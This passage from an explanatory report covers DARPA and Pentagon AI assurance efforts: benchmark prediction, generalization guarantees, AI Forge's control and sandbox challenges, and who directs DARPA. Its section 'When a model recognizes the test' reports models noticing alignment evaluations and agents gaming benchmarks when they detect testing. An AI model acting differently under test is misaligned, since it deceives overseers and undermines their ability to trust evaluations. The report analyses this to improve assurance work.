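The map helps most when there are few questions. With 64 MATH questions, scoring them directly works better. Helm and colleagues report that the method can cut the number of questions more than tenfold, but the most favorable cases slightly overstate its benefit. On translation, using the map with one question gave an error of 3.9 points, close to the 3.5 points from scoring 16 questions, but guessing the average without testing the new model gave an error of only 4.9 points.

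This is useful for an office that has to check many versions of a model, since a full run of LegalBench takes 2,047 answers. But the method predicts a score on an existing benchmark, so it reduces the number of answers needed without showing that the result carries over to military work. The researchers also warn that it may be less accurate for a model that is much better than all the reference models. That limits its use for the newest commercial models, which the Pentagon wants to adopt quickly. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, drops the requirement that all the models answer the same questions. Its method compares answers to similar questions, and it beat the baselines on two large benchmark suites. It is unclear whether AIQ paid for that work.

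*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter kind of guarantee. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author, belongs to the Maryland and New York team, but whether AIQ supported this paper is also unclear. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that came next. The paper's theorem limits how much higher the average loss can be on newly drawn tokens than on the training data. The limit tightens as models grow, partly because larger models lose less accuracy when engineers compress them.

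In the paper's worked example, the training loss is about 2 and the theorem adds at most 1.8, giving a bound of about 3.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for blind guessing. The guarantee is much better than guessing, but it is loose, and it applies to a compressed and slightly altered copy of the model. It also covers only the average over text like the training data, so a model could satisfy it and still give a commander a false answer about a bridge.

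So far, researchers can prove some things about averages, under assumptions that are hard to check for a new model in a new setting. None of these results guarantees that a generative model will do a particular military task correctly. AIQ still has time, because DARPA planned two 18-month phases and left combinations of skills and the choice of model designs to the second. Counting from SRI's award, the first phase would have ended in November 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the evaluation due then.

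### When a model recognizes the test

AIQ's predictions depend on models behaving in use as they do in tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a difficulty with this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

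A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the figure does not show how often the model changed its behavior. But it does make clean trials weaker evidence. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, 300 successes provide a bound for situations that look like tests and may reveal little about others. More trials of the same kind don't help. The evaluators would have to make tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by drawing them from actual work, or find evidence that does not depend on the model's behavior.

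The problem is less serious for a question like whether a model can do arithmetic, since a model has little obvious reason to get a sum wrong because it has recognized a benchmark. It is more serious when the question is whether an agent, a model that carries out a task through many steps, will stay within its orders. The map of models is also vulnerable because it is built entirely from test answers. A theorem about a model's design would be less vulnerable, but AIQ's evaluation teams still plan to test the theories on models.

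### AI Forge

DARPA addresses this problem directly in AI Forge, a newer program developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a program. DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement (2026) describes the program as a way to fund research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial use.

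DARPA's *AI Forge* report, published in June 2026, lists 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability (trying to explain why a model behaves as it does), AI control (keeping a system within its operators' intent), and adversarial robustness (working properly under deliberate attack). The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to revise them every six months.

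Two of the challenges are about assurance in the strict sense. In "Predictive evaluation for mission assurance", DARPA seeks tests that credibly predict how an agent will perform. It writes that capable agents can "game" today's static benchmarks when they detect that they are being tested. It wants testers to deliberately disrupt the environment, probe for deception, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. In "Credible benchmarking for adversarial robustness", it seeks measurements of robustness under attack that certification officials could rely on.

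Several other challenges could supply evidence for an assurance case. Research on causal interpretability aims to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a model's decision, which might reveal problems that testing misses. Another challenge asks for sandboxes, restricted environments that provably limit what an agent can do. If the sandbox gives an agent no route to an outside network, the agent can't send secrets there, whatever the model produces. As with the backup controllers in Assured Autonomy, the proof covers the conventional software around the model. Such a guarantee is probably more attainable than one about the model's answers, but it doesn't improve the answers themselves.

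The program offers university teams access to advanced commercial models and large-scale computing. In the first round, teams get this access through the cloud, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform. Teams estimate the model and computing credits they need, with no fixed limit per project, and leave cloud costs out of their main budget. It is unclear whether cloud access will let them examine the internal workings of commercial models, as much of the interpretability research would require.

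In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), program manager Matthew Marge described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that Sablon joined, handles applications and contracts, and a governing council picks the winners after a "Pitch Day". GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results yet.

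## Who directs DARPA's AI programs, and who carries the results into use?

The Under Secretary can give DARPA orders, but DARPA's director normally chooses the agency's programs. The armed services decide whether to adopt the results. The principal director for Trusted AI and Autonomy had no formal power over any of these decisions. A January 2026 memorandum kept this arrangement but added a yearly review of DARPA by the Under Secretary.

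### Who can give DARPA orders

The Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E))* (2020), also known as Directive 5137.02, gives the Under Secretary "authority, direction, and control", the Pentagon's formal phrase for full supervisory power, over DARPA's director. Formally, the Under Secretary could tell DARPA to start, change or end an AI assurance program. The directive also makes the Under Secretary responsible for the department-wide research strategy and for periodically reviewing whether the department's organizations, including DARPA, are investing in line with it.

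The Under Secretary has much less power over the services' laboratories, which answer to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Congress reduced that power further in the defense act for fiscal year 2020. According to GAO, the act removed the Under Secretary's authority to set policy on and supervise how the department allocates its research money.

DARPA's charter is Department of Defense Directive 5134.10, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013). Under it, the director sets investment priorities, prepares the annual budget, allocates money to projects and supervises the work. The charter also tells the director to look "beyond today's known needs and requirements". The Secretary of Defense selects the director on the advice of the officials who supervise DARPA.

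DARPA's 2013 charter is out of date because it places the agency under an acquisition and technology post that the department abolished in 2018. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, shows only one later amendment, made in September 2017, before the reorganization. In April 2025 the department issued a new charter for the Missile Defense Agency, which also reports to the Under Secretary. The 2020 directive shows who supervises DARPA's director, and the old charter is still the best guide to what the director decides.

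### How the decisions worked for ANSR

For example, Neema launched the ANSR program, and under the charter, DARPA's director decided whether to fund it.

The director sends DARPA's budget estimates to the Comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Senior officials, including the Under Secretary, review spending proposals before the president's budget goes to Congress. The process can take almost two years from proposal to funding, according to GAO. The Under Secretary therefore had regular chances to object to ANSR, but there is no public record of an objection. It is also unclear who decided to cut the program's budget sharply for fiscal year 2026.

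DARPA also arranged the evaluation. ANSR's red team, like Kitware in AIQ, is separate from the researchers it checks but works for DARPA, which started the program. So a Navy office considering an ANSR tool might reasonably want its own tests as well.

Nobody outside DARPA has to accept the result. The Army Cyber Institute's part in the research gives the Army early knowledge of the technology but doesn't commit any Army unit to using it.

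### Did the trusted AI area work with DARPA?

Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for Trusted AI, could advise on research across the department. The 2021 law, as GAO describes it, required the official for each area to tell the Under Secretary about efforts that were duplicative, poorly coordinated or out of line with the department's mission. If ANSR had been repeating an Air Force project, for example, Sablon could not have ordered DARPA to change course, but she could have warned Under Secretary Heidi Shyu, who had that authority.

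Her comparison of budgets with the roadmap covered only the military departments, not defense agencies such as DARPA. Roadmaps had limited influence even over the services. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*) that most principal directors under Michael Griffin, Under Secretary in the first Trump administration, "were in charge of roadmaps, but not money". Some people who controlled budgets "refused to execute" the roadmaps, the official said. Shyu created the trusted AI area after Griffin's tenure, but the same arrangement continued under her. The official also mentioned a new effort, which Emil Michael had not announced, to give principal directors some budget authority.

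DARPA and the trusted AI area both reported to the Under Secretary. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists DARPA among the agencies that report to the Under Secretary's office, separately from the assistant secretaries' offices, one of which managed trusted AI. This shared reporting line made cooperation possible, but it isn't evidence that they cooperated.

There is little public evidence of joint work. Shyu's $4.9 billion figure for trusted AI and autonomy included DARPA research, so her office sorted DARPA's spending by area, but her staff could have done that accounting without consulting Sablon or any DARPA program manager. The 2020 directive also calls for groups of specialists from the services and agencies to align their research and avoid overlap. Such a group could naturally have compared Sablon's AI Hubs with ANSR, but no public account describes a meeting where this happened.

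Informal contact between DARPA and the principal directors is quite possible. Some directors told GAO that they relied on their own professional networks because official data was incomplete. The office had given them no guidance on whom to consult for their roadmaps, so DARPA's involvement would have depended on whom each director knew.

Robert Mantz, the senior official for contested logistics, previously held a senior role at DARPA, according to the Department of War's list of officials for the six new areas, but his current area is not AI. Sablon's later employer, Riverside Research, helps run AI Forge, but that doesn't show that the two offices coordinated while she was in government.

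### How a result reaches the armed forces

DARPA's charter requires the director to find ways to speed the transition of technology into use. DARPA can demonstrate a technology, keep the military services informed and, if they ask, help with their prototypes. But a program office, the team that buys and maintains a particular system, generally decides whether to adopt it. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in his January 9, 2026 memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, that "program offices own the last mile".

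Even the Under Secretary's own projects can stall if no service is willing to take them on. The Joint Fires Network gives commanders a shared picture of targets and helps them plan strikes across services and allied forces. GAO reports that it was unclear which military department would lead the prototype's development, so the Under Secretary's office had to lead it. Officials there said having the authority to direct the transition would have simplified the process. The network is now moving into a program led by the Air Force.

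The prototyping programs run by the Under Secretary's office have a much better record, with reported transitions for 42 of 50 projects in fiscal year 2023 and 11 of 14 in 2024. In the largest program, the services typically pay at least half the cost of a project, so they have usually shown that they want the technology before it is finished. These rates are a poor standard for judging DARPA, which is chartered to work on needs that the services may not have recognized yet. The rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the office defines a transition as the transfer of a prototype to a military program but labels a project "no transition" only if it missed its technical goals or failed to inform such a program. It is unclear how the office counts a prototype that informed a program but that nobody adopted.

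The budget process is another obstacle. If a Navy office tests a DARPA monitor for uncrewed boats and wants to install it, the office may wait almost two years for money through the normal process, and by then the research team may have moved on to other work. To shorten this wait, Hegseth's memorandum requires each portfolio acquisition executive, an official in charge of a group of weapons programs, to set aside money for adding new capabilities quickly, starting with the fiscal year 2028 budget. The Navy could then pay for the monitor from money it already has, if the executive chose it over other upgrades.

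A second source of money is a program called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which buys finished products from small or nontraditional defense companies. Michael (2026), in the House testimony *On Science and Technology Posture*, reported more than $800 million for 32 projects in the last year. A university's verification software would not qualify as it stands. A company would first have to turn it into a finished product the military can buy.

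The CDAO, the office that leads AI adoption, could be a more direct customer for research on AI assurance. The 2020 directive required the Under Secretary to work with the department's chief information officer on moving AI research to the forces. Hegseth's memorandum makes the CDAO responsible for supporting AI and data infrastructure across the department. Michael told the subcommittee that Hegseth had also put him in charge of the CDAO, so he now supervises both it and DARPA.

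The CDAO could use AIQ's methods itself, for instance to predict how a new version of a language model will perform before offering it to staff. But it couldn't put an ANSR search system on an Army drone unless the drone's program office agreed to integrate and maintain it. There is no public evidence so far that the CDAO has adopted results from either program.

RACER, a DARPA program on robotic vehicles for rough terrain, comes closer to military use. Michael said DARPA had demonstrated the vehicles alongside Army units and shown that robots could take on some of the most dangerous tasks. Soldiers' experience with the vehicles could create demand for them, but a demonstration is still an earlier step than entering an Army program.

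### What the January 2026 memorandum changed

Hegseth's memorandum made the Under Secretary the department's "sole" chief technology officer and the leader of an "innovation ecosystem" of six organizations. The six are DARPA, the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit (which helps the military adopt commercial products), the Strategic Capabilities Office (which finds new uses for existing weapons), the Test Resource Management Center, and the Office of Strategic Capital (which helps finance critical technologies).

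Hegseth abolished three overlapping councils and replaced them with a CTO Action Group that the Under Secretary chairs. The group is supposed to track progress using standard dashboards, focus on exceptions and remove obstacles. The services' innovation leaders must take part in its quarterly reviews. If a program office ignored a promising DARPA tool, the group would be an obvious place to raise the issue. But the services keep their own budgets, and the program offices still choose what to adopt.

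DARPA's chain of command stayed the same. The memorandum says that DARPA and the CDAO "shall continue to be aligned" under the Under Secretary. The larger changes concerned the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, a short announcement from the Under Secretary's office, also names those two as the organizations that the new structure would align under the chief technology officer.

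Hegseth also promised that the six organizations would "build and deliver with operational independence" while the chief technology officer sets direction and priorities. An attachment explains what this means for the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office, including the legal authorities their directors keep, but has no similar passage for DARPA. DARPA's independence therefore still depends on its old charter and on how much the Under Secretary chooses to intervene. An order from the Under Secretary to prioritize AI assurance would clearly count as direction, while an order to drop one ANSR team in favor of another would look like interference in operations. The memorandum doesn't define the boundary between the two or specify who would settle a dispute.

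The most important change for DARPA is probably the yearly strategy and portfolio review. The Under Secretary must hold one for each of the six organizations, with help from the assistant secretary whose work is closest to that organization's. For DARPA, that would presumably be the assistant secretary for science and technology, who leads "technology innovation", the category in which Hegseth placed DARPA. The reviews are meant to ensure that every organization "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". The first reviews were due by July 8, 2026. It is unclear whether DARPA's took place.

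The memorandum also changed the part of the Under Secretary's office that had managed trusted AI. Hegseth made the assistant secretary for critical technologies responsible for policy on adopting commercial products and, once Congress had been notified, renamed the post assistant secretary for commercial technologies. The office could still demand evidence that a product is dependable, but the memorandum doesn't give it a specific task in AI assurance.

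Hegseth ordered the department to revise all its charters and directives to match. The official list includes changes made as late as June 2026 but still shows no new amendment to the 2020 directive or DARPA's charter.

### Would closer control help?

Michael argued to the House subcommittee that DARPA, the other innovation offices and the military laboratories had "often operated with disparate strategies and without a unifying set of priorities". He blamed this for duplicated work and for technologies that never reached the forces. His argument included no example of duplication involving DARPA.

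GAO found better evidence of the problem in the services. For example, the Under Secretary's staff told GAO that they had been unable to consolidate the services' separate investments in GPS alternatives, even though Congress wanted them to. But the Under Secretary already had full authority over DARPA, so tightening that relationship does little about the services. GAO's proposal to let the Under Secretary certify research budgets would address the services' spending more directly. It would also cover defense agencies, giving the Under Secretary a formal check on DARPA's budget.

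The main argument for leaving DARPA alone is that it exists to pursue ideas no military service has asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) credits DARPA-funded research with leading to military and commercial technologies. According to GAO, the lawmakers who negotiated the 2016 law creating the Under Secretary's post also expected the new office to experiment and to have the "latitude to fail".

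A yearly test of military impact is a particular problem for assurance research. ANSR began with components in simulation, so it could hardly have shown an effect on the battlefield after one year. Even when the research works, its benefit is hard to see. If a monitor stops a drone from misidentifying a car, it prevents an accident, which is much harder to show a reviewer than a faster drone. Hegseth did write that some efforts would take years and that the department would sustain them where the outcome justified it. Whether this protects ANSR or AIQ depends on how far reviewers accept better evidence of safety as an outcome.

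Choosing projects centrally can also cause problems. Between 2021 and 2025 the Under Secretary's office ran the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which paid the services to develop prototypes that several of them could use. Navy officials complained to GAO that the chosen projects did not always fit the Navy's priorities. Army officials first thought the money was extra, then learned that the department would cut their other research funds to offset it. Although the office reported transitions for 19 of 23 projects in 2023, the department proposed canceling the program two years later.

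The best case for closer control is in testing. The 2020 directive puts the Under Secretary in charge of policy for developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system, and lets the Under Secretary approve the test plans of selected programs. The Test Resource Management Center, which also reports to the Under Secretary, can already certify whether the services' testing budgets are adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore require a drone program to show how its neural network behaves in unfamiliar conditions and make sure that the service budgets for the tests. Program offices would then have a reason to use tools from Assured Autonomy or ANSR, and DARPA's director could keep choosing the research. No public document shows Shyu or Michael using these powers to bring a DARPA assurance tool into use.
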